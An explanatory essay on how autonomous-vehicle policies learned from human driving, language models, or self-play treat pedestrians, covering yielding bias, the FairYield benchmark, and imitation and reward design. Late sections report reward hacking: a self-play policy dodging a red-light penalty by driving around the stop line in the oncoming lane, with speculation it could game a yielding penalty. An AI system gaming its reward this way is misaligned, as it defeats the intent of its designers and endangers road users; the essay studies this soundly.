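Location can work the same way as the jacket. If group B lives mostly in neighbourhoods where drivers seldom stop, a policy that learns local yielding rates will stop for group B less often, even without any information about the people themselves. Walking speed is another possible proxy. Haddad and colleagues suggest that drivers may lose patience with older pedestrians because older people walk slowly. A policy that receives only a pedestrian's position and speed could still learn to yield less often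 to slow walkers.

The same reasoning partly contradicts Bhat when applied to Austin. Drivers there yielded more than half the time to every group in the table, including people with signs of housing insecurity (60.3%) and people crossing non-compliantly (65.2%). A policy that was given one of these features at a time and always took the most likely action would therefore yield to every group, which would remove the disparity. The disparity would persist if the policy instead sampled its actions from the learned frequencies.

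The disparity could return when several features occur together. The Austin coefficients give a 45% chance that a driver fails to yield to a White woman aged 40 or under who shows signs of housing insecurity and crosses against the signal, with everything else as in the starting case. The policy would therefore stop for her. For a Black woman in the same position, the chance is 51%, and the policy would drive on. The estimates are too uncertain to rely on a difference that small, but they show how a modest bias could decide whether the policy stops for people whom drivers already treat worst.

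Bhat's list also leaves out the pattern a policy would probably learn most readily, which is to yield less to people who cross against the rules. By the Austin model's estimates, Black pedestrians were about 50% more likely than White pedestrians to cross non-compliantly, and people with signs of housing insecurity were 178% more likely than those without. A policy that learned this pattern would therefore yield to both groups less often on average, even with no information about race or housing. Part of this may be unavoidable, since a car has less time to stop for someone who appears unexpectedly. But a policy copied from drivers would also reproduce any cases in which drivers had time to stop and refused.

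*Using Infrastructure to Boost Safety in a PNT World* (Haddad and Bhat, 2025) also offers the labelled data from the footage for training and checking programs that use roadside sensors to detect road users and predict what they will do. A program that predicts drivers' behaviour ought to learn that they yield less to a man pushing a cart, because a warning system that assumed they yield equally to everyone would fail him when he most needed it. The harm arises when a self-driving car copies the predicted behaviour and yields less to him too.

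### FairYield and general-purpose models

Some researchers now propose letting a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, make some of an autonomous vehicle's decisions. Others use vision-language models, which also accept images. These models are attractive because they seem to have common sense about situations that no engineer has written rules for. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the FairYield benchmark at King's College London to test whether that common sense includes bias about which pedestrians to yield to.

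Their first method, the "All Else Being Equal" test, changes one fact about the pedestrian and keeps the rest of a written scene the same. The researchers started with 23,812 street images that each showed one pedestrian, and chose 3,346 in which the person was close to the car and began to cross in the following frames. A vision-language model described each image in up to five sentences. The researchers then removed any mention of gender and discarded descriptions that implied the driver had to stop, which left 3,157 scenarios.

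They made copies of every scenario, each adding the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone or wealth, and asked four language models whether the car should stop. The models were Qwen-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is much larger than the other three. They took whichever answer a model gave the higher probability, as a policy does when it always chooses the most likely action. A slight shift in probability can therefore flip the decision in a borderline scene, so a large gap in stop rates does not necessarily reflect a strong preference.

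Qwen-3 showed the largest differences. It stopped for 92% of pedestrians with no gender given, 61% of those described as female and 10% of those described as paralysed. The last figure may partly reflect a contradiction in the test, because the scenes describe people starting to cross and Qwen-3 may have treated a paralysed person as not about to step out. But that explanation does not account for its comparatively low stopping rates for pedestrians described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD.

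The other language models' answer was to stop the car in nearly every scenario. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of pedestrians described as paralysed and for at least 99.6% in every other disability category. Mistral stopped for 98% of women and 97% of men, a difference that is statistically significant only because there were so many scenarios. GPT-4o's differences were also small. It stopped slightly less often for pedestrians described as Muslim, Christian or Sikh than for those described as Jewish, and gaps as small as half a percentage point were statistically significant.

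Testing models with photographs is harder, because researchers rarely have two images of the same scene that differ only in the pedestrian. Yoldas and colleagues therefore designed a "Self-Consistency" test for vision-language models. They first asked a model whether the person intended to cross and whether the car needed to stop for that person to cross safely. When it answered yes, they asked whether the car should stop and, separately, what the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity and other characteristics were. They then checked whether the model's stopping decisions varied with the characteristics it had guessed.

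The results differed by model. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of pedestrians it classified as having fair white skin and for none it classified as having very dark skin. SPHINX, by contrast, stopped for 20% of those it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as White. Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35% of women and 28% of men. GPT-4o refused to classify people's characteristics, so the team left it out of this test.

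These numbers are weaker evidence than the text results, as the researchers acknowledge, because the scenes differ in other ways and the models' guesses may be wrong. The low rates are also a problem in themselves, because a model that gives such inconsistent answers would be unfit to drive, regardless of who was crossing. Even after a model had answered that the car needed to stop, the median rate at which it answered that it should stop ranged from 30% for Qwen-3-VL to 1% for LLaVA-NeXT.

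### Whether "inherit" is the right word

The FairYield results give only limited support for the idea that models inherit their bias from drivers. Qwen-2.5-VL's lower stop rate for pedestrians with dark skin resembles the findings from Portland, and Qwen-3-VL's preference for women resembles those from Austin. But the test covered so many models and characteristics that some matches were likely even if the models had learned nothing from drivers.

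Other model results differ from the human pattern. Qwen-3 stopped least for women, whereas Austin drivers yielded less to men, and most studies reviewed by Haddad and colleagues found that drivers favour women. SPHINX favoured Black pedestrians, while the staged experiments mostly found the opposite among drivers. The clearest mismatch concerns disability, where Yoldas and colleagues report the most consistent bias across the models they tested. Goddard and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Harrell in which drivers yielded more often to a pedestrian with a cane. A 2020 study in England found no significant difference for people using a wheelchair or walking stick.

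Some of the models' bias may therefore come from what people write rather than how they drive. Language models learn from text that mentions disability or gender in many contexts unrelated to traffic, and those associations could affect their answers about a crossing. Yoldas and colleagues did not trace the causes. None of these studies tested inheritance directly, which would require training the same policy twice, on recordings with and without a known disparity, and comparing how the two versions treat pedestrians.

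The tests were also far removed from real driving. Apart from GPT-4o, the models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. The researchers did not tune the models for driving, and they tested them on still images or written scenes rather than in a vehicle. A developer would normally train a model further on driving data, which could weaken the biases it learned from text or add those of drivers. The small differences in GPT-4o's results are weak evidence that larger models are less biased, because it stopped for almost everyone, and a test can reveal little about a model's preferences when the model nearly always gives the same answer.

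### Reducing the gap

One remedy is to remove a pedestrian's identity from the information the policy receives. On average, the models that Yoldas and colleagues tested were more likely to stop when the description gave no personal details. The model that described the street images mentioned gender 258 times without being asked, so its descriptions would need filtering. But filtering does not remove proxies such as the jacket in the invented example, where a policy that samples without seeing the group still has a gap of about 7 points. Hiding a detail also does not always make a model more likely to stop, since Mistral stopped less often when the description left out gender.

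Filtering can also remove information a careful driver would want, such as whether someone is blind. Developers would have to decide which characteristics justify driving differently. Yoldas and colleagues mention another possible remedy, steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. They tested neither steering nor filtering as a way to reduce the bias.

Developers could instead correct the recordings, for instance by weighting encounters in which drivers yielded to group B more heavily until the two groups' rates match. To do this, they need to know which group each pedestrian belongs to. In Austin, trained coders working from distant video could sort skin tone into only three broad bands, and the team dropped 357 of the 3,124 encounters because records were incomplete or something about them was unclear. Keeping only the encounters in which drivers yielded would avoid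 the need for labels, but the policy would never be trained on a case where driving on was right.

Goddard and colleagues suggest leaving drivers less discretion, for example with signals that pedestrians can activate. Kahn and colleagues recommend further markings and stricter enforcement for the same reason. Marking the Belmont Street crossing made nearly everyone's crossing quicker and left no racial difference in waiting time, but the first car still stopped less often for Black pedestrians, and drivers still stopped closer to them.

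An autonomous vehicle could follow a stricter rule than a human driver, such as yielding to everyone waiting at a marked crossing when it can stop safely. That would remove discretion from the decision, but the car could still yield to some groups less often because it fails to detect them. Martim Brandão, one of the FairYield researchers, had earlier found that pedestrian-detection programs miss some groups more often than others.

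Whatever the remedy, developers need to check how often a driving policy yields as well as how much that differs between groups. Drivers at the unmarked Belmont Street crossing treated Black and White pedestrians about equally, but they mostly didn't stop for either. A better check would run a complete driving policy in a simulator and repeat the same encounter, changing only the pedestrian's appearance, as the text scenarios do for language models.

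## Copying recorded driving: ChauffeurNet and Waymo's later work

A policy trained by imitation can match its recordings closely and still drive badly. The invented examples with groups A and B left out this problem by having the policy do what human drivers did. Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, described the problem in 2018 and have since published several ways of dealing with it.

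### ChauffeurNet's view of the street

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a neural network to plan a car's path from simplified overhead images of the street. A separate perception system produced these images from camera and laser data, each covering 80 by 80 metres. They showed lanes, crossings, stop signs, traffic lights, speed limits, the intended route and the car's own recent positions, with all other road users drawn as rectangles. The network predicted the car's next ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and a controller calculated the steering and acceleration needed to reach them.

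The rectangles gave the policy a pedestrian's position, size and movement over the past second, but not whether an old man at the kerb was looking across the road. They also left out skin colour and clothing, although a policy could still use proxies such as walking speed.

The training data came from about 60 days of continuous driving. The paper gives the number of examples as both 26 million and 30 million. The team left out highways and long periods when the car stood still. Imitation alone was enough for simple situations in simulation, where the network stopped at stop signs and red lights and followed straight and curved lanes.

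The network did much worse when something was slightly unusual. When a car was parked at the side of the road, the network hit it in about half of 20 trials and sometimes got stuck behind it. In another 20 trials, the network's car started off-centre and at an angle to its lane before a bend, and it never recovered.

### How small errors grow

Human drivers spend nearly all their time near the middle of the lane, so the recordings mostly show what to do from there. If the car drifts 20 cm to the left, the scene looks slightly different from anything in the recordings, so the policy's next prediction is slightly worse and the car drifts further. A few seconds later it may be halfway over the line, and the recordings contain no examples of how to get back from there.

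Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, set a limit on the damage. Suppose that, in situations human drivers encountered, the policy departs from the human's choice with probability ε at each step, and that no single step can cost more than 1. If J is the expected total cost over T steps, then:

J(policy) ≤ J(human) + T²ε

The square arises because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and each mistake can spoil every step after it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this quadratic growth does occur in some problems.

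Suppose a policy makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000. ChauffeurNet's steps are 0.2 seconds apart, so 100 steps last 20 seconds. The table gives the expected number of wrong steps under different assumptions about what happens after a mistake.

| Assumption | 20 seconds (100 steps) | 40 seconds (200 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Each mistake affects one step | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Each mistake spoils ten steps, then the car recovers | up to 1 | up to 2 |
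| The car never recovers from its first mistake | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| Upper limit, T²ε | 10 | 40 |

Doubling the length of the drive doubles the errors if the car can recover, but almost quadruples them if it cannot. Real policies recover from some of their mistakes, so the limit is a worst case. Still, *ChauffeurNet*'s recovery test suggests that a policy trained only on good driving may be close to the "never recovers" row.

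*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, without further assumptions, no training method can avoid the squared growth in errors, even if it can query the expert during training. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) finds that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions vary continuously, as steering does. It also finds that errors do not compound in this way if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

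DAgger, which Ross and colleagues proposed, is one way to widen the range. The policy drives, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and training starts again with those answers added to the data. If the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes, the extra error grows in proportion to T instead of T². On a public road, though, collecting those situations would mean letting a poor policy drift towards other people.

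### Braking for the wrong reason

A policy can also learn to respond to the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a policy whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the policy can learn to brake when it sees the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When the policy is driving, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so the policy never gets the cue to start braking.

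A car's own recent motion can mislead a policy in the same way. Bansal and colleagues warned that a network could learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down. To prevent this, they hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples. The finished model behaved correctly in all 20 scenarios they tested with and without the stop sign.

de Haan and colleagues also reprint results from an earlier driving experiment in a simulator based on the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's history predicted recorded actions better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4). The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem,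 because the policy learns to repeat its previous action.

A driver yielding at a crossing may brake for several seconds, so most recorded moments of yielding show a car that is already slowing. A copycat policy could predict nearly all of these moments correctly by continuing to slow down, but still fail to learn when to start yielding, which is when the driver first notices the pedestrian and lifts a foot off the accelerator.

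### Synthetic mistakes and penalties

Bansal and colleagues addressed drift by adding artificial errors to the recorded driving. They shifted the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path back to where the human driver had gone. They gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve.

Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles. The team kept them because the real recordings contained no collisions, which gave the network nothing to learn from about avoiding one. They also added a penalty for any overlap between the car's predicted position and another road user:

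collision penalty = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

The sum runs over every pixel in an image W pixels wide and H high. B is the probability that the car will occupy a pixel, and Obj is 1 where another road user is present and 0 elsewhere. A similar penalty applies to pixels outside the road.

This penalty depends on the area of overlap. Each pixel covers a 20 cm square of road, so a pedestrian drawn as a 60 cm square takes up 9 pixels and an ordinary car about 200. The penalty for driving completely over a pedestrian is therefore about a twentieth of the penalty for driving completely into a car. The paper does not discuss this imbalance. It may have made little difference to a network trained to avoid overlap altogether, but it shows that a penalty for collisions does not automatically reflect how much harm they do.

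The penalties alone did not solve the parked-car problem. Switching off imitation in a random half of the training examples helped most, leaving only the penalties and other information about the scene to guide the network in those examples. Each result in the table comes from 20 simulated trials.

| Training, with each change added to the last | Hits the parked car | Recovers from an off-centre start |
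|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | About half | Never |
| Synthetic disturbances | About half | At least half |
| Penalties for collisions and leaving the road | About half | At least half |
| Imitation switched off in half the examples | 10% | Always |

Some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable, because the car sometimes approached too fast to steer around the obstacle. But the final model was also sometimes more aggressive. In two of 20 trials behind a slow car, it tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. A version that kept imitation on at half strength did better in that test, although it still hit the parked car about half the time.

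On 10,000 test examples, the imitation-only model stayed closer to the recorded paths than the final model did, even though it drove much worse. Closeness to human driving is therefore a poor measure of safety as well as a weak moral standard. The team then used the final model in a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns, but they judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. None of their three main simulated tests involved a pedestrian.

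### Rare encounters and a simple safety reward

Shifting the car's path can produce new collisions, but it cannot show how a careful driver responds when somebody steps out from behind a van, and few recordings show this either. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched almost 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for unusual and difficult events and, after human checking, kept about 0.03%, or roughly 2,000 miles. Those miles cover all kinds of rare events, including debris and emergency vehicles as well as pedestrians. When training adds up prediction errors across all recordings, such a small share has little influence on the result.

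Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tried to make up for this with reinforcement learning. They trained a policy to increase the sum of two terms:

expected total reward + λ × average log π(human action | situation)

The second term is imitation, weighted by λ. The policy learns what to do in familiar situations from the recordings, but it has to rely mainly on the reward in situations that no human driver recorded.

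The reward was deliberately simple. The policy lost points when it came within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and lost more the closer it got. For example, it lost 0.6 points at 40 cm from another vehicle. The paper's formula mentions only vehicles, but one of its examples involves a pedestrian, so the formula may be loosely worded.

The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To find difficult cases, the team trained a second model to predict whether an existing Waymo planner would have a collision or near miss when driving a segment in simulation. They used its predictions to select the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of a separate set of recordings. The table shows how often each policy hit something or left the road after training on the hardest 10%.

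| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, unselected segments | Distance covered compared with human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Imitation while driving in simulation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

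On the hardest segments, the failure rate fell from 4.21% to 2.59%, the 38% improvement for which the paper is best known. On unselected segments, the combined policy did slightly worse than the better imitation method, but the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it could be chance. The unselected segments came from different recordings, so their failure rates are not directly comparable with the others.

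The combined policy also made less progress, which gives a car fewer chances to hit something. This probably does not explain the whole gain, because Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car travel further without a large rise in failures, although a large reward made it less safe.

In one scenario, the imitation policy hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while the combined policy left enough room. But the reward did not cover traffic rules, which the combined policy could learn only from the recordings. In a sample of 40 failures from each policy, the combined policy caused seven collisions by moving into another lane, and the imitation policy caused none of this kind.

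The simulation may distort these results. Other vehicles and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements whatever the policy did, so a car that slowed unexpectedly could be hit by one that would have braked in real life. Fifteen of the combined policy's 40 failures were collisions of this kind. The fixed movements also make yielding hard to study, because a simulated pedestrian who waited in the recording will keep waiting even if the car stops.

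### Whose driving the companies copy

*ChauffeurNet* says little about who its drivers were, though its subtitle refers to "imitating the best". It calls the recordings "expert driving" and describes filtering them by type of road and movement, but does not mention choosing drivers for how they treated other people.

Waymo was more explicit about its data in a later paper, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by safety drivers, the people who sit behind the wheel of the company's test vehicles. They call this choice "a quality measure" and excluded any miles the software had driven. They also removed duplicates and looked for varied and interesting scenes, including negotiations with pedestrians and cyclists over who goes first. Professional drivers in marked test cars presumably yield more often than drivers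 in Milwaukee did, but the dataset description doesn't include a yielding rate.

Even when the driver to be copied is carefully selected, the training data can still include ordinary drivers. Waymo's models learned to predict the movements of eight road users at a time, who could include other motorists as well as the Waymo car, so some of what the network learned about driving came from whoever happened to be nearby. The policy can treat other motorists' movements as something to expect rather than imitate, but the same network predicts both their movements and the Waymo car's.

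Larger models trained with more computing power predicted these movements better, and Baniodeh and colleagues report that the models also drove better in simulation. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the gains from imitation levelled off after about 20,000 scenes in a different simulator. Developers still need to choose the drivers carefully, because a model that predicts its drivers more accurately will also match their yielding rate more closely, whether that rate is high or low.

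### Paths that people have rated

Many researchers now work on end-to-end models, in which a single network turns camera images into a planned path. Xu and colleagues released 4,021 segments of rare events for testing such models, taken from both human and autonomous driving. For some segments they added people's ratings, so that a model could score well for a good path that the recorded car had not taken.

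The raters first found the moment when the car had to make an important decision. Software generated up to 64 paths for the next five seconds and narrowed them to about a dozen. The raters picked three, including at least one good one, and scored each by deducting points from 10. They deducted 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress. They could deduct more when a path had several faults.

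These rules build some judgements into the ratings. They deduct as much for a single safety fault as for unnecessary braking and slow progress combined, and they have no category for courtesy. If the law does not require a driver to stop for someone waiting at the kerb, a path that drives past might lose no points, while one that stops could lose a point or two for excessive caution. The instructions do not tell raters to reward stopping, though a rater who considers it the right response could still score it highly.

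A model gets the full score of a rated path if its own path is close enough to the rated one after three and five seconds. The score falls quickly as the distance grows beyond that, but never below 4, so a path that hits a pedestrian can get the same score as one that takes a harmless wrong turn.

The measure's tolerances are wide for judging behaviour at a crossing. For a car that starts at 50 km/h, a model's path can be up to 4 metres ahead of the rated one after three seconds and 7.2 metres after five. If the best path stops 2 metres before a crossing, a model that stops 5 metres further on, in the middle of the crossing, can earn full marks. The measure would probably not detect the difference in stopping distance that researchers found on Belmont Street.

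The ratings measure something other than similarity to the recorded driver. Across 19 submitted models, those that stayed closer to the recorded path tended to score only slightly better. Poutine, the highest-scoring model that Xu and colleagues discuss, scored 7.99 after reinforcement learning with the rating measure as the reward. AutoVLA, which used closeness to the recorded path as its reward, scored 7.56. The researchers think the choice of reward explains much of the difference between the two models' gains from reinforcement learning, but the models also had different training data.

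Another dataset, covering rare situations in south-west Germany, records experts' reasons as well as their driving. Its paper, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), is titled after its main finding. A model that can explain why the car should slow down for a cyclist may therefore still plan a path on which the car does not slow down.

### Results for pedestrians and cyclists

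Overall scores can hide poor treatment of particular road users. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) explains that Waymo's overall rating score is the average of eleven category scores, including one for pedestrians and one for cyclists. A model that scored two points lower on cyclists would lose only 0.18 points overall. The category scores must exist, but Xu and colleagues discuss only the overall figures.

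In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) report separate results for pedestrians. They tested two end-to-end models, LEAD and SimLingo, in simulation without further training. The models had driving scores of 94.7 and 85.1 out of 100 on a standard test, but their scores fell to about 40 on the new set of 100 routes, most of them through roadworks.

On ten routes with pedestrians crossing unexpectedly, LEAD collided on 70% and SimLingo on 50%. On 15 routes with pedestrians or other vulnerable road users hidden from view, the rates were 60% and 40%. Both sets of routes are small, and the rates include any collision, even with other vehicles. The paper gives no separate figures for cyclists.

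In one test, a child ran across the road on a stormy night. SimLingo's camera showed the child only 0.65 seconds before the collision, less time than many human drivers need to react, and the car hit the child at 35.9 km/h. LEAD had 1.2 seconds. It braked, then sped up again and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. A careful driver might already have been driving more slowly in such poor visibility.

Sahu and colleagues do not say whose driving the two models learned from, so the failures are not direct evidence about copying human drivers. The failures do show that a model can score well on average and still respond poorly to pedestrians.

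### What came from the recordings

In the Waymo studies, ordinary lawful driving came mostly from the recordings. ChauffeurNet learned to stop at red lights and stop signs without any specific penalty for ignoring them. Imitation also made the car's movements easier for others to anticipate. By contrast, a policy that Lu and colleagues trained only on rewards swerved and accelerated abruptly, and in one example it slowed down in an intersection and another car hit it from behind.

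Recovering from mistakes and keeping clear of obstacles depended much more on what the engineers added. ChauffeurNet learned to return to its lane by training on synthetic disturbances, and the penalties helped it pass parked cars once the team relaxed imitation. In the later study, only the policy trained with a safety reward left room for the person getting out of the double-parked car.

These additions do little to make a car yield to someone waiting at a crossing. ChauffeurNet's collision penalty applies only when the car's predicted position overlaps with another road user, and the later reward applies only within a metre. A car that drives past a pedestrian standing two metres away incurs no penalty under either rule, and a reward for progress would encourage it to keep going. Whether it stops depends mainly on what the recorded drivers did, so a policy trained on drivers like those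 in Milwaukee could avoid every collision and still leave most pedestrians waiting. To change that, developers would have to record more considerate drivers, ask raters to give credit for yielding, or reward yielding directly.

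## Driving learned without human examples

A policy trained through self-play never sees a person drive, so its behaviour gives some idea of what engineers can get from a reward alone, and of what human examples contribute.

### How self-play works

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a very large experiment of this kind at Apple. In the simulator, Gigaflow, one neural network controls up to 150 road users on a shared map. Each road user starts at a random point on the road and has to reach a destination. The network receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users but not their destinations.

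A car earns 1 point for each goal it reaches. If it hits something, it loses α + 0.1v points, where v is its speed in metres per second and the simulator picks α at random between 0 and 3 for each car. It also loses points for leaving the road, crossing a stop line at a red light or braking harshly, and earns a little for moving along its lane. The random weights make some cars drive recklessly and others cautiously, and the policy has to cope with all of them because it cannot see another car's weights.

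At first the cars swerve off the road and crash. Every car runs the same network, so the traffic improves along with the policy. One test blocked all but one lane of a highway. After about 90 million km of simulated driving, every car merged without incident, although nobody had shown the network how to merge. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

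### How human-like the driving was

The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three standard driving tests. In traffic made up of its own copies, all set to drive cautiously, it averaged over 3 million km between incidents. This is not comparable with the American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, because human drivers share the road with people who drive differently from them.

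Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also call the driving "surprisingly human-like". Their main evidence is the policy's score of 0.62 on a Waymo test that compares simulated road users with recorded ones. Recorded human driving scores 0.72 and a policy that keeps everyone motionless scores 0.50, so 0.62 is only about halfway between them. The test combines nine measures, such as speed, acceleration and distance from the road edge, but none of them records who gave way to whom. A simple script controlled the pedestrians.

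### A smaller experiment on the map of Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) looked more closely at traffic rules. The researchers hope eventually to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Each simulated scene had 32 vehicles in a 200-metre square, along with parked cars and pedestrians who crossed the road on fixed paths, at crossings and elsewhere.

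The table shows the main parts of the reward. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, and the weights C vary at random between 0 and 1.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint on the route | +0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle | −C × (1 + 0.1v) |
| Hitting the edge of the road | −C × (1 + 0.1v) |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −C |
| Braking, accelerating or cornering too hard | up to −0.01 per step |
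| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 per step |

The policy also receives small rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and parallel to it. The reward has no term for giving way. The paper describes the collision penalty only for vehicles, but it presumably covered pedestrians too, since the policy learned to avoid them.

The team trained two networks and used the Transformer for its tests of traffic rules. The Transformer had about a tenth as many parameters as Apple's policy and trained on 57 years of driving. Its average driving scores on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator were 17 to 29 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for Apple's policy.

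Collisions explain little of that gap. Across all three sets of routes, the Tartu policy hit other vehicles 15 times and a pedestrian once, which Sisask and colleagues consider broadly similar to Apple's result. It lost far more points by taking wrong turns, getting stuck and breaking rules. The team reviewed 110 red-light violations and attributed about 84% to a difference in what the two simulators count as running a light. In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way the policy's designers did not intend.

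Most of the 117 stop-sign violations that the team reviewed created no danger. In 62%, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a danger.

In a separate test based on Waymo recordings, the Tartu policy collided in 2.2% of scenarios, compared with 0.43% for Apple's. It also covered 20% more distance than the human drivers did in the same time.

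### Who gave way in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues then built 63 scenes in which one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached from a side road with a stop line. The cars would collide if neither changed speed. The traffic norm is clear, because the stop line requires the driver on the side road to give way.

No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes and the car on the side road in only 41%. Chance alone could easily produce that split. The team repeated all 63 scenes with the stop lines hidden from the policy, and the outcome changed in just one, where the side-road car gave way only when the line was hidden.

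Sisask and colleagues also tested 64 scenes at pedestrian crossings. The car stopped 39% of the time when the pedestrian was waiting at the roadside. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped 14% of the time, passed behind the pedestrian 71% of the time and passed in front 15% of the time. They count passing behind as yielding, so the yielding rate for pedestrians already crossing is 85%.

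The car stopped more often for someone standing still than for someone walking, which makes some sense if the only aim is to avoid a collision. A person walking at a steady pace is easy to predict, so the car can steer for the space behind them, whereas a person standing at the kerb might step out at any moment.

The 39% yielding rate is higher than the 16% observers counted in Milwaukee, so a policy trained without human examples is not necessarily less considerate than one that copies people. The comparison is rough because the speeds and streets differed, and the Tartu study includes no yielding rate for the city's human drivers.

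### Why the reward leaves priority open

Suppose two cars approach a junction at 50 km/h, and a car that waits loses 0.05 points for making less progress. Under the Tartu reward, with the collision weight at its maximum, each car loses about 2.4 points if they crash at that speed.

| | Side-road car waits | Side-road car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road car waits | Each loses 0.05 | Main-road car loses 0.05 |
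| Main-road car goes | Side-road car loses 0.05 | Each loses 2.4 |

If both cars go, they crash, and if both wait, they waste time. The two outcomes in which one car goes and the other waits are equally good by this reward, and once the cars have settled on either one, neither gains by changing. The reward therefore favors avoiding the crash but doesn't favor having the side-road car wait. People decide who waits by a convention, which the stop line marks.

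Cars that train together could have learned to use the line as a signal, which would have reduced hesitation. Perhaps they did not need it, because each car could already predict the other's next move from its position and speed. That works while both cars run the same policy, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to stop and may not brake in time if it pulls out. In CARLA, two of the Tartu policy's collisions happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop, and Sisask and colleagues conclude that it relies too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

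More training may not fix this. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested self-play policies in traffic made up of their own copies and in traffic that followed a simple set of rules. Training alone did not close the gap between the results in the two kinds of traffic, even after 100 billion steps of experience. The paper credits random reward weights with making Gigaflow's policy more robust, but varying the weights doesn't give the side-road car a duty to wait.

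The self-driving car has even less reason to stop for the waiting pedestrian than for the car on the side road. If p is the chance that the pedestrian steps out and gets hit, driving on loses 2.4p points on average and stopping loses 0.05, so driving on is better whenever p is below about 2%. The car has no reason to stop for a pedestrian who clearly intends to stay on the kerb, however long they have been waiting.

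A collision penalty can therefore teach a policy to respond to a threat to someone's safety, but it accounts for that person's fair claim to cross only when ignoring the claim might cause a crash.

### What a reward for yielding would add

Sisask and colleagues suggest penalising a car that passes a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. In the example above, any penalty over 0.05 points would make stopping worthwhile even if the pedestrian never moved. The penalty should apply only when the car could have stopped safely. Engineers can work this out from the car's speed and distance, as the observers in Gainesville did.

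Defining who is waiting is harder. The Tartu policy receives an object's size, position and speed but not its type, so it has little to distinguish a pedestrian at the kerb from a post of the same size. It cannot detect whether someone wants to cross or is waiting for a bus. The policy might also find ways around the penalty, as it did with red lights. For example, it could pause briefly and set off again before the pedestrian has moved.

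Priority between cars is even harder to judge. Sisask and colleagues write that they have not yet found a general method for deciding whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line. A car may cross the line without slowing and do nothing wrong if the main road is clear, or it may stop too late, after forcing someone else to brake.

Even a well-designed penalty would cover only the situations its designers anticipated, such as marked crossings. The convention would also still come from people, but engineers would write it into the reward instead of letting the policy learn it from recordings.

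### Would more realistic pedestrians help?

One reply is that these simulations were too crude. In Tartu, the simulated pedestrians walked along fixed paths whatever the cars did. In Gigaflow, pedestrians were in effect very small cars, with the same steering and rewards. Real pedestrians hesitate, step forward and sometimes insist on crossing, and a policy trained around pedestrians who did this might learn to give way.

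In *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), pedestrians and cyclists learn by self-play alongside the cars, each with their own way of moving and their own rewards. Pedestrians have destinations across the road and lose points for walking in the road outside a crossing. A car's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian.

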